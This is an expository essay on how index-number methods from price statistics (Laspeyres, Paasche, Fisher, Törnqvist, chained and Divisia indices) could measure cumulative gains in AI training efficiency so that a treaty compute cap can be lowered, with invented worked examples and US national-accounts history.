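# Fixed-basket and chained indices for measuring cumulative gains in AI training efficiency

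## What a falling compute cap has to measure

The training compute of an AI model is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so several proposals for controlling advanced AI include a compute cap, which is a legal maximum on the FLOP that anyone may use in a single training run. The cap is a proxy for a limit on capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, explained in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* why it did not propose limiting capability directly. Nobody knows what a model can do until after training, and by then containing it may be impossible. A developer can calculate the compute of a run before starting it, and inspectors can check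 the figure by monitoring the chips.

A fixed cap written in FLOP loosens over time because researchers find better network designs, training procedures and data, so the same 10^24 FLOP yield a stronger model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that in the extreme case, where AI systems took over AI research and software progress sped up sharply, measures of computing power would soon be out of date for the leading developers. Holding capability steady requires lowering the cap as methods improve, and lowering it by the right amount requires a single number for how much they have improved since the cap began. Statistical offices have long produced this kind of number for prices, so their methods are the obvious ones to borrow.

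### Proposals for a cap that falls

In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for a ceiling on training compute and wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries. He gave no starting figure for the ceiling and no method for calculating the reductions.

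That autumn, Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, proposed a global cap of 10^24 FLOP in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), which he put at around the size of ChatGPT. A multinational consortium would revise the cap, because new techniques make AI systems more powerful at a given level of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the proposal into treaty language, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 FLOP, and a conference at least once a year to review the ban's threshold.

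Miotti's wording leaves some doubt about whether the thresholds may rise as well as fall. In his summary of the treaty, he writes that they will need to be lowered over time. Article III, the operative text, provides only that they "will be updated", though it recognises that dangerous systems will require fewer computing resources as algorithms improve. The difference matters to a regulator working from uncertain estimates, because only "updated" would let the parties raise a cap again after discovering that they had cut it too far.

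MIRI itself published a more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its example agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Existing models would stay in use, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The limit was well below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimated that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

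The parties could change these thresholds during or after negotiations, and MIRI expected the thresholds to become outdated quickly. It imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. MIRI cites an estimate that training efficiency triples each year, though it suspects the true pace is faster. At the estimated rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 9 × 10^24 FLOP did with the original methods. The larger figure is nearly twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B.

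Once in force, the agreement would also prohibit research into better algorithms, and monitors would probably check declared runs against a list of methods that existed beforehand. If that prohibition worked perfectly, the thresholds would hardly need to change. Revising them compensates for any progress made before the agreement starts and any that monitors miss later.

Not every plan for slowing AI relies on reducing compute. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project about an international deal to delay superintelligence, regulators let training runs grow but try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from added compute.

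Another option is to limit measured performance, which would remove the need for an efficiency estimate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour the idea but warn that developers could game the score. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. They also worry about overhang, meaning algorithmic progress that developers have discovered but are not allowed to use. Anyone who broke the limit could use it immediately. A falling compute cap also creates an overhang, and its size is easy to calculate.

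### Compute requirements, multipliers and the cap

The *compute requirement* of a performance level is the FLOP needed to reach it with the methods of a given year. An *efficiency multiplier*, which some researchers call a compute-equivalent gain, is the old compute requirement divided by the new one at the same performance. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency multiplier relative to some reference method. The research group Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach interactive model*, where "physical" FLOP are those available in a year and "effective" FLOP are the same FLOP adjusted for better algorithms.

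In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, illustrates all three with made-up numbers. He supposes that a company trains its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, which relates compute to performance, the company finds that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency multiplier is the ratio of the larger compute requirement to the smaller, about 3.3. With the 2025 methods as the reference, the new model's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP.

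The simplest rule that does what Yudkowsky asked for divides the original cap by everything gained since:

cap in year *t* = starting cap ÷ *G*

Here *G* is the cumulative gain, the efficiency multiplier between the methods of the starting year and those of year *t*. It equals 1 at the start. Neither Yudkowsky nor Miotti wrote the rule down, but it follows from the definitions if the aim is to keep the largest permitted amount of effective compute constant. With MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP and a gain of 3.3, the new cap is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a run at that cap is equivalent to 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. The calculation assumes that a gain measured on a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP also holds at a hundredth of that size. This is doubtful, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more in larger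 runs.

Any proportional error in *G* directly changes the amount of capability that the law permits. Suppose that the true gain is 10 and the regulator's estimate is 8. The cap becomes 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods, and developers may go 25 per cent beyond the intended limit. If the estimate is 12.5, the cap becomes 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest legal run falls 20 per cent short of the intended limit.

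Deliberately overestimating efficiency gains, even out of caution, would make the cap harder to police because it would lower the cap further. MIRI calculated that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the smallest cluster that its agreement would monitor, would take 730 days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. If the cap were cut tenfold, the same chips would reach it in 73 days. The monitoring threshold is also a rough floor for the cap. MIRI set that threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and a hundredfold cumulative gain would lower the cap to the same level.

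The overhang also grows with *G*. A developer who breaks the cap and returns to a run of the original size multiplies its effective compute by *G* in one step, or tenfold after a tenfold efficiency gain.

### The likeness to prices

Better methods might not cut every compute requirement by the same factor. A new collection of computer code, for example, might help a great deal with programming and much less with general knowledge. If the factor were always the same, any test of performance could be used to measure *G*. An invented example with two training targets shows why uneven gains make *G* harder to measure.

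| Training target | Compute requirement, starting year (FLOP) | Compute requirement, now (FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set score in programming | 6 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 6 |
| A set score in general knowledge | 4 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 2 |

If developers make one run at the programming target and one at the general knowledge target, the two runs together took 10^24 FLOP at the start and take 3 × 10^23 now, a gain of 3.3. If they instead make three programming runs for every general knowledge run, the four runs took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the start and take 5 × 10^23 now, a gain of 4.4. The training methods are the same in both calculations, but a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to 3 × 10^23 in the first and to about 2.3 × 10^23 in the second.

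Measuring gains in training efficiency raises the same problem as measuring inflation. When bread and rent rise by different percentages, the overall inflation rate depends on how much weight each gets. Statisticians specify a basket, a list of goods with a weight for each, and track its cost. For training efficiency, the basket is a set of training targets. The compute required to reach a target corresponds to a price, the number of runs aimed at it to a quantity, and the target's share of all FLOP to a share of spending.

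With one run at each target, the compute required in the example has fallen to 0.3 of its starting value, and *G* is the reciprocal of that figure. The cap falls with compute requirements so that the compute it allows achieves as much as before, just as an index-linked pension rises with prices so that it buys the same amount.

The shares of compute also change over time. Programming took 60 per cent of the FLOP in the starting year and takes a third now, although developers still make one run of each kind. The statistician has to decide which year's shares to use.

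The analogy with a consumer price index is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, mainly because the weights mean something different. A consumer price index rests on a theory of the household. People's purchases reveal something about what they value, and economists can ask how much money would keep a household as well off as it was before prices changed. Shares of FLOP have no such theory behind them. Developers divide their compute according to what customers pay for and what rivals are doing, while the regulator cares about danger. Take the cap of 3 × 10^23 FLOP from the example and suppose that the multipliers hold at every scale. A run at that cap is worth 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of the old methods in programming, 80 per cent above the original limit, and only 6 × 10^23 in general knowledge. If programming is the dangerous skill, using the average has in effect loosened the cap where it should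 have stayed fixed. A regulator could instead weight targets by danger and use the same index formulas, but could not rely on price theory to choose those weights.

Quantities are also hard to choose. A count of training runs is a poor guide to how much a capability matters, because a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, whereas a household has to buy bread every week. The cap distorts the count further, because no legal run can aim for targets just beyond the limit, even though those targets are the reason for having one.

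A price collector can read the price of bread off a shelf, but the company in Davidson's example inferred the 10^26 FLOP figure from a curve. Nobody ever trained the 2025-style model with that amount of compute.

Because such inferences are weak over long distances, it is better to make them over short ones. A company will usually compare its new methods with the ones they replaced, not with those of ten years earlier, which may be unable to reach the new level of performance at any affordable scale. A regulator would then receive a series of comparisons, perhaps a gain of 3 in one year, 2 in the next and 4 in the year after, and would naturally multiply them to get a cumulative gain of 24. For a single target this is exactly right, because each intermediate compute requirement appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and so cancels out. With several targets, and weights that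 change between model generations, the requirements may not cancel, and the product can differ from the result of comparing the first year directly with the last. How should gains estimated over successive model generations be combined?

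## Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices of training efficiency

Combining gains over ten years first requires a way to measure the gain between two years. Economists have several formulas for averaging uneven price changes, and these usually give different answers even when the measurements are exact.

### Four formulas

Write *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the price of a good in the base year and the current year, *q*₀ and *q*₁ for the quantities that people buy, and Σ for a sum over all goods. In 1823 Joseph Lowe proposed that the government draw up a list of articles in general use and compare what the list cost in different years. He did not settle which year's quantities belonged on it. Base-year quantities give the formula that Étienne Laspeyres published in 1871, and current-year quantities give Hermann Paasche's of 1874:

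Laspeyres price index = Σ*p*₁*q*₀ ÷ Σ*p*₀*q*₀

Paasche price index = Σ*p*₁*q*₁ ÷ Σ*p*₀*q*₁

The Canadian economist Erwin Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, calls the two equally plausible and recommends averaging them. The Fisher index, which bears the name of the American economist Irving Fisher, is their geometric mean:

Fisher price index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Törnqvist index averages the price ratios themselves. Each ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ has as its exponent the good's average share of spending over the two years, (*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2, and Π stands for the product over all goods:

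Törnqvist price index = Π(*p*₁/*p*₀)^((*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2)

For training efficiency, the compute requirement *c* replaces the price and the number of runs replaces the quantity. The gain *G* is the inverse of the index. Every target in the basket has to be a specific level of performance, such as a given score on a given test, because a multiplier may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the multiplier as a function of the compute used, so a single multiplier is the value of that function at one reference amount of compute or, equivalently, at one level of performance.

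In *Index Numbers*, a guide for users of economic statistics, Oulton (2006) explains the Laspeyres and Paasche price indices by the question each is used to answer. For training, the Laspeyres gain measures how much less compute the base year's runs would take with today's methods, while the Paasche gain measures how much more compute today's runs would have taken with the base year's methods.

Both gains are averages of the efficiency multipliers. Let *m* = *c*₀/*c*₁ be the multiplier for a target, and let *s*₀ and *s*₁ now be the target's share of all FLOP in each year. In the Laspeyres formula, each term *c*₁*q*₀ equals *c*₀*q*₀ ÷ *m*. Dividing by the base year's total FLOP turns *c*₀*q*₀ into *s*₀, so

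Laspeyres gain = 1 ÷ Σ(*s*₀/*m*)

which is a harmonic mean of the multipliers, with base-year shares as weights. In the Paasche formula, each term *c*₀*q*₁ equals *m* × *c*₁*q*₁, and the same step with the current year's total gives

Paasche gain = Σ(*s*₁ × *m*)

The Paasche index of efficiency is an arithmetic mean of the multipliers, weighted by current shares. In textbooks on prices, the Laspeyres index is the arithmetic mean and the Paasche index is the harmonic mean, because those indices average price ratios, and an efficiency multiplier is the inverse of a price ratio.

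### A worked example

In this invented example, two targets, A and B, each need 100 units of compute in year 0, and developers make one run at each. A year later, A needs 50 units and B needs 10, and developers make one run at A and five at B.

| Target | Requirement, year 0 | Requirement, year 1 | Multiplier | Runs, year 0 | Runs, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

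The base-year basket contains one A run and one B run. It took 200 units in year 0 and would take 60 now, so the Laspeyres gain is 200 ÷ 60 = 3.33. The current basket contains one A run and five B runs. It takes 100 units now and would have taken 600 with the old methods, so the Paasche gain is 600 ÷ 100 = 6. The Fisher gain is √(3.33 × 6) = 4.47.

Averaging the multipliers gives the same results. Each target took half of the FLOP in both years, since one run of 50 units uses as much as five runs of 10. With equal weights, the harmonic mean of 2 and 10 is 3.33 and the arithmetic mean is 6.

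| Formula | Requirement index | Efficiency gain | Cap, starting from 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 0.300 | 3.33 | 3.00 × 10^23 |
| Paasche | 0.167 | 6.00 | 1.67 × 10^23 |
| Fisher | 0.224 | 4.47 | 2.24 × 10^23 |
| Törnqvist | 0.224 | 4.47 | 2.24 × 10^23 |

The Laspeyres cap is 1.8 times the Paasche cap, although both come from the same perfectly known data. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices agree exactly only because there are two targets with equal shares. If developers had made 20 runs at B, the Fisher gain would be 5.29 and the Törnqvist gain 5.69.

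Holding target B at its original limit would require a cap of 10^23 FLOP, which would cut the permitted effective compute for A to a fifth of what it was.

### Why the two baskets disagree

Half of the runs in the Laspeyres basket aim at B, the target that came to need little compute, compared with five out of six in the Paasche basket. If developers had kept to one run at each target, the baskets would have been identical and both gains would have been 3.33. The four extra runs at B therefore account for the whole difference between the Laspeyres gain of 3.33 and the Paasche gain of 6.

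An exact formula connects the two requirement indices:

Paasche index − Laspeyres index = covariance of *c*₁/*c*₀ and *q*₁/*q*₀ ÷ mean of *q*₁/*q*₀

The covariance and the mean both use base-year shares as weights. In the example, the requirements changed by factors of 0.5 and 0.1 and the runs by factors of 1 and 5. The covariance is −0.4 and the mean change in runs is 3, so the Paasche index is 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 below the Laspeyres index of 0.300. The covariance is negative whenever runs move towards the targets whose requirements fell most. The Laspeyres requirement index is then higher than the Paasche index, so it gives a smaller efficiency gain and the cap stays higher.

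Diewert treats this as the normal case for prices, because shoppers buy more of what has become relatively cheap. The shift does not have to be large. In the example, the gap opened even though developers did not devote a larger share of their compute to B.

It is less certain that developers behave like shoppers. Oulton gives the counterexample of a country that produces mainly for export. Supply conditions may drive the quantities there, and the goods that grow fastest may be those whose relative prices are rising. Similarly, once a training target becomes easy, developers may move their runs to targets that are still hard. If they had made five runs at A and one at B, the Paasche gain would have been 2.3, and the Laspeyres cap would have been the lower of the two. A regulator that picks Laspeyres to get a generous cap, or Paasche to get a strict one, is guessing which targets developers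 will put their runs into.

The choice of formula can matter more when the multipliers vary more, and they may vary enormously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale of capability and looks for later models that reached the same level with less training compute. The reductions ranged from 2 times to 400 times, with a median of around 10 times a year. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there is little data, so part of the range must be noise. But if the extremes were real multipliers for two targets, each with half of the FLOP in both years, the Laspeyres gain would be 4, the Fisher gain 28 and the Paasche gain 201. The cap would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^23 with the Laspeyres index and to 5 × 10^21 with the Paasche index, which is below the level at which MIRI's plan would begin to monitor training runs.

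AI prices vary even more, and are a poor substitute for compute requirements. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, better algorithms account for only about a threefold decline a year. A regulator who used the raw price declines in any of the four formulas would cut the cap far too fast.

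### Tests of a formula

Economists have tried to settle the choice by listing properties that a good index should have and checking each formula against them. The simplest is the identity test, which requires the index to equal 1 if no price has changed, even if quantities have.

All four formulas pass the identity test, but average FLOP per run, a number that inspectors could easily collect, fails it. This measure is the equivalent of the average price per item sold, which Moritz Drobisch preferred to compare, although he wrote down the Laspeyres and Paasche formulas before Laspeyres and Paasche did. Diewert and Shimizu (2025) recount in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* that Laspeyres devised the identity test to discredit Drobisch's method. Suppose that A and B need 50 and 10 units per run in both years, but the number of runs changes from one of each to one of A and five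 of B. The average falls from 30 units to 16.7, which looks like a 1.8-fold gain even though no method has improved.

The time reversal test requires that swapping the two years turns the index into its reciprocal. If the index shows prices doubling from the first year to the second, it should show them halving from the second to the first. Fisher and Törnqvist pass this test, but Laspeyres and Paasche fail it. In the worked example, the Laspeyres requirement index going forwards is 0.3. Going backwards, year 1 becomes the base and supplies the basket, and the index is 600 ÷ 100 = 6. The product of the two is 1.8, but it should be 1.

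An average that fails the time reversal test can give a regulator two different gains from the same data. The arithmetic mean of the two requirement indices is 0.233, a gain of 4.29, but the arithmetic mean of the two gains is 4.67, and there is no reason to prefer either. The geometric mean gives 4.47 both ways. Diewert reports a proof that it is the only symmetric average of Laspeyres and Paasche that passes the test, provided that doubling both indices also doubles the average. Some economists see no point in the test because a price index only runs forwards, as does a cap, and Diewert accepts that it may matter less when the index is used for compensation, as with a pension.

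Transitivity, which economists usually call circularity, requires that the index from year 0 to year 1, multiplied by the index from year 1 to year 2, equals the index from year 0 to year 2. All four formulas fail this test, so multiplying yearly gains can misstate the cumulative gain.

Two simpler indices, the Lowe and the Jevons, pass the test. A Lowe index uses the same basket for every comparison. A Laspeyres index becomes a Lowe index if the statistician keeps the year 0 basket when comparing year 1 with year 2, instead of switching to the year 1 basket as the Laspeyres formula requires. A Jevons index is a geometric mean that gives every good equal weight.

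| Formula | Identity | Time reversal | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | passes | fails | fails |
| Paasche | passes | fails | fails |
| Fisher | passes | passes | fails |
| Törnqvist | passes | passes | fails |
| Lowe (one basket throughout) | passes | passes | passes |
| Jevons (equal weights) | passes | passes | passes |

Irving Fisher suspected that only constant weights could satisfy transitivity, but he thought they were wrong in principle because each pair of years needs its own weights. By 1926, Alexander Konüs and Sergei Byushgens had largely proved his suspicion correct. A formula that is transitive and meets a few other mild conditions must be a geometric mean of the price ratios with constant weights. The Lowe index is an exception only because its basket comes from outside the two years being compared, which the theorem does not allow for.

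Diewert objects that such weights ignore how much people spend on each good. The objection has less force for a regulator who weights targets by danger. Such a regulator could therefore fix the weights and take the geometric mean of the multipliers. Yearly gains would then multiply to the correct cumulative gain, though the weights would be somewhat arbitrary and an international body might find them hard to negotiate.

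Diewert and Shimizu list 21 tests besides transitivity and show that only the Fisher index passes them all. How strongly this favors the Fisher index depends on the choice of tests. One test requires that a price index multiplied by a quantity index of the same form equal the change in total spending. In the worked example, the Fisher requirement index is 0.224 and the Fisher index of runs is 2.24. Their product is 0.5, which matches the halving of total FLOP. Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy accepted that the two indices should multiply to the change in total spending but saw no reason for them to share a formula.

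### Superlative indices

Another argument for Fisher and Törnqvist comes from economic theory. Suppose a household always finds the cheapest way to reach a given standard of living. Its true cost-of-living index is the least it must spend to reach that standard at the new prices, divided by the least it had to spend at the old prices. Nobody can observe a standard of living, but if the household's preferences take certain mathematical forms, a formula that uses only prices and quantities gives the true index exactly.

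Diewert asked in 1976 which index formulas are exact for a description of preferences or technology that is general enough to be believable. He called a description *flexible* if it can match the value, slopes and curvature of any other well-behaved description at a given point, and an index *superlative* if it is exact for a flexible description. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices are superlative, but Laspeyres and Paasche give the true index only in special cases, such as when a household buys goods in fixed proportions whatever their prices.

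The result means that a superlative index can be calculated without estimating the parameters of a flexible description of the goods. Oulton notes that such a description has about *n*(*n* + 1)/2 unknown parameters for *n* goods. The British Retail Prices Index has over 600 items, which makes more than 180,000 parameters, and estimating them would take thousands of years of data.

Little of this carries over to training, because we can learn little about danger from developers' choices of runs. The approximation also holds only near a point, and a tenfold fall in a compute requirement is far from any starting point. The choice of superlative formula rarely matters with ordinary price data, but in the variant with 20 runs at B, the two gains differed by almost 8 per cent after one year. Diewert and Shimizu also say that the Fisher index is likely to be more sensitive to outlying observations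 in detailed data, which is a drawback where one badly measured multiplier could be 400.

The case for using the Fisher gain to set a cap is therefore more modest. It treats both years alike and always lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche gains, which are each defensible.

### Keeping one basket

A law might work better with a fixed basket, which both sides can read before they sign. During the American Revolution, the Massachusetts legislature adjusted its soldiers' pay according to the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Statisticians still like fixed baskets because they are easy to explain to the public. A treaty could list the targets and their weights in an annex, and anyone with the same estimates of compute requirements would calculate the same cap.

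A fixed-basket index is also quicker to produce. The Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist formulas all need the current year's quantities, which statistical offices often receive late or never. An AI regulator might get these quantities more reliably under MIRI's plan, since developers would need its approval for larger training runs, but its count would omit smaller runs.

The best reason to fix the weights is that developers cannot then change them. The weights in a Paasche index depend on which runs developers choose to make. In the worked example, the four extra runs at B lowered the Paasche cap from 3 × 10^23 to 1.67 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers who understood the formula would have delayed those runs or described them as something else. They would have no reason to do so if the cap used a Laspeyres gain, but no choice of weights prevents them from concealing better methods.

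A fixed basket becomes less representative as training changes. Diewert says that base-year quantities cannot be used indefinitely. He adds that if the basket includes goods like computers, whose prices and sales behave very differently from those of other goods, the Laspeyres and Paasche indices are very likely to diverge considerably within five years.

The harmonic mean makes this worse for a cap. If target A in the example makes no further progress after year 1, half of the weight in the year 0 basket stays at a multiplier of 2. The Laspeyres gain can then never exceed 4, however little compute B needs, so the cap never falls below 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the multiplier for B reached 1,000 and still applied at that scale, the largest legal run would be equivalent to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, 250 times the original limit.

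Targets also become obsolete. Developers no longer train models to reach a score that every model exceeds, so analysts have to estimate the compute it requires from small experiments unlike any training run in use. The benchmark behind the target may be saturated, with all current models scoring close to the maximum, in which case it cannot measure further progress among them. The new targets that developers care about have no weight in the old basket. Moving to the current basket does not fully solve this, because calculating the Paasche gain requires estimating the compute that old methods would have needed for targets that nobody could reach at the time.

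AI prices provide some evidence of how much a fixed list can miss. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measured the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, from January 2025 to July 2026. Indices that followed the same models from month to month fell by about 7 per cent a year. An index that adjusted for the rising capability of the models on sale fell by about 40 per cent a year, though the uncertainty range is 10 to 59 per cent. A basket of performance targets is somewhat less exposed to this problem because it counts a new model that reaches an old target more efficiently, but it still misses progress on anything outside the list.

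The classic tests don't help here because they assume that the same goods are on sale in both years. *Tests for price indices in a dynamic item universe* (2018) proposes five new tests for markets where goods enter and leave.

The obvious remedy is to replace the basket from time to time, but a new basket can change the gains recorded for past years. Oulton reports that when American statisticians moved the base year of the national accounts from 1982 to 1987, growth rates changed for every year back to 1929. Economists can accept such revisions, but a developer needs to know on the day a run starts whether it is legal. In the worked example, switching to the year 1 basket would raise the gain already recorded from 3.33 to 6, and would put a run of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP that had been within the cap 50 per cent above it. Lowe wanted a new basket every five years. If the new basket applies only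 from the day it takes effect, past caps stand, and the regulator has to join the two series in a year for which it has figures from both.

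## Linking year-to-year comparisons into a chain

A regulator who replaces a fixed basket has to join the new series to the old one by multiplying the gain up to the changeover by the gain since. A chained index does this every year, so each basket only has to cover the comparison between two neighbouring years.

For each new link, the regulator would:

1. take two neighbouring years, or two neighbouring generations of models, and list the targets that have a compute requirement in both;
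2. work out each target's share of all FLOP in each of those years;
3. put the multipliers and shares into a two-year formula, such as Fisher's, to get the link;
4. multiply the cumulative gain so far by the link.

Over *T* years this gives

chained gain = *G*(0,1) × *G*(1,2) × … × *G*(*T*−1,*T*)

where *G*(1,2) is the link from year 1 to year 2. Only the last factor is new each year. The earlier ones stay as they were, so a change in this year's shares cannot alter last year's cap.

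A target that nobody could reach last year has no requirement from that year to compare with, so it is left out of this year's link and enters the next one. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat AI service prices this way in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They take the lowest price in each tier of model performance and chain monthly Fisher links over the tiers that existed in both months, so a new top tier enters a month late. On this index, prices per token fell by about 97 per cent a year, or 94 per cent after adjusting for the growing length of models' answers. For training, they use a single published estimate that compute requirements fall by about two thirds a year, so they have no series of comparisons to chain.

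Late entry is a drawback for a cap because the index never counts the progress that first brought a target within reach, which happened before the target entered the chain.

A chain also needs items that last from one year to the next, which is a reason to build it from levels of performance rather than particular models. The model-by-model indices in *The Price of Intelligence* missed most of the price decline for this reason. In the three months when the quality-adjusted index moved most, models already on sale moved its logarithm by at most 0.002, and almost all of the movement came from new models such as DeepSeek-R1.

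Economists first proposed chaining to handle new goods. The German economist Julius Lehr proposed it in 1885, and the English economist Alfred Marshall did so independently in 1887. Both saw that a comparison between this year and last year can include a recent invention that is missing from a basket from twenty years ago.

### Ten years of uneven progress

In this invented example, the compute required to reach target A halves every year, and the compute required to reach target B falls by three quarters every year. After ten years, the multipliers are 1,024 for A and 1,048,576 for B. Target B accounts for 10 per cent of all FLOP in year 0, and its share rises by eight percentage points a year to 90 per cent in year 10, with target A accounting for the rest throughout.

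For the first link, B's share is 10 per cent in year 0 and 18 per cent in year 1. The Laspeyres link is the harmonic mean of the two multipliers with the year 0 shares:

1 ÷ (0.9/2 + 0.1/4) = 2.11

The Paasche link is the arithmetic mean with the year 1 shares:

0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 4 = 2.36

The Fisher link is the geometric mean of these two figures, 2.23, which lowers a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 4.5 × 10^23 after one year. The regulator then repeats the calculation for years 1 and 2, when B's share is 18 and 26 per cent, and for each later pair of years. By the last link, the Laspeyres figure has risen to 3.39 and the Paasche figure to 3.80, because most of the compute now goes to the target that improves faster.

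Multiplying the ten links gives the chained gains below. The direct gains compare year 0 with year 10 in one step.

| Formula | Direct gain | Cap from direct gain (FLOP) | Chained gain | Cap from chained gain (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1,138 | 8.8 × 10^20 | 15,658 | 6.4 × 10^19 |
| Paasche | 943,821 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 68,577 | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| Fisher | 32,768 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 32,768 | 3.1 × 10^19 |
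| Törnqvist | 32,768 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 32,768 | 3.1 × 10^19 |

The direct Laspeyres and Paasche gains differ by a factor of about 830, while the chained ones differ by a factor of only 4.4. The Fisher gain is 2.8-fold a year, slightly below the threefold rate that MIRI cites. Even so, every cap in the table is far below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

The direct indices differ so much because their baskets contain runs at A and B in very different proportions. If A and B needed equal amounts of compute in year 0, developers made nine runs at A for each run at B that year. By year 10 they made 9,216 runs at B for each run at A. Neither mix represents the decade as a whole. The mix changes much less over a single year, and the Paasche link exceeds the Laspeyres link by only 12 to 19 per cent. But the Paasche link is higher every year, so over ten years the gaps compound to the factor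 of 4.4 that still separates the chained indices.

Frequent links are essential here. If the regulator updated the basket only every five years, as Lowe wanted for prices, the chained gains would be 2,199 with Laspeyres and 488,294 with Paasche, and would still differ by a factor of 222.

### The continuous limit

If yearly links do better than five-yearly ones, monthly links might do better again. The French economist François Divisia took this to its limit, with weights that change at every instant. Oulton derives the index from total spending, the sum of price times quantity over all goods. At any moment, the growth rate of total spending is the sum of two averages, one of the growth rates of prices and one of the growth rates of quantities, both with current spending shares as weights. Divisia took the average for prices as the growth rate of the price index. The equivalent for training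 is

growth rate of *G* = Σ(*s* × growth rate of *m*)

where *s* is a target's current share of FLOP and *m* its efficiency multiplier.

In the example, A's multiplier doubles once a year and B's doubles twice. When B's share is *s*, the average is (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 2, or 1 + *s* doublings a year. B's share rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, so the average over the decade is 1.5 doublings a year. That makes 15 doublings in ten years, a factor of 2^15, or 32,768.

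Nobody can calculate a Divisia index from real data, because it requires the shares at every moment. Oulton recommends Fisher or Törnqvist links as the best approximations. A Törnqvist link uses the average of the shares at its two ends. If the shares move in a straight line between them, the Divisia index would use the same average. This is why the Törnqvist gain in the example is the same whether the regulator chains or not. In 1999, Alterman, Diewert and Feenstra proved a more general version of this result for prices and spending shares that follow smooth trends.

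The perfect agreement of the direct Fisher index depends on the symmetry of the example, in which B ends with the share that A had at the start. If B's share instead rises evenly from 10 to only 50 per cent, the Divisia gain is 8,192, and the Törnqvist index gives that figure whether it is direct or chained. The chained Fisher gain is 8,655, nearly 6 per cent above the Divisia gain, but the direct Fisher gain is 24,434, about three times the Divisia gain. One of the two gains averaged in the direct Fisher formula is the Paasche gain, which is 524,800 here. It is an arithmetic mean of the multipliers for A and B, which are so unequal that the larger one almost entirely determines the result.

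When trends are smooth, chaining therefore does not change the Törnqvist index. A regulator who prefers the Fisher index should chain it when progress is this uneven, even if every trend is smooth.

### The American national accounts

The closest historical case is the measurement of US economic growth. Until 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP figures, valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. This was simple, and for a long time the choice of base year made little difference.

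According to BEA's *Alternative Measures of Real GNP*, computer prices fell by about 15 per cent a year between 1982 and 1988, when measured with a price index that allowed for rising quality. Sales grew rapidly at the same time. A fixed base year keeps valuing each unit of computing power at its old, high price, so computers come to dominate measured growth. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated that the American economy grew in 1998 by 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 6.5 per cent at 1990 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices.

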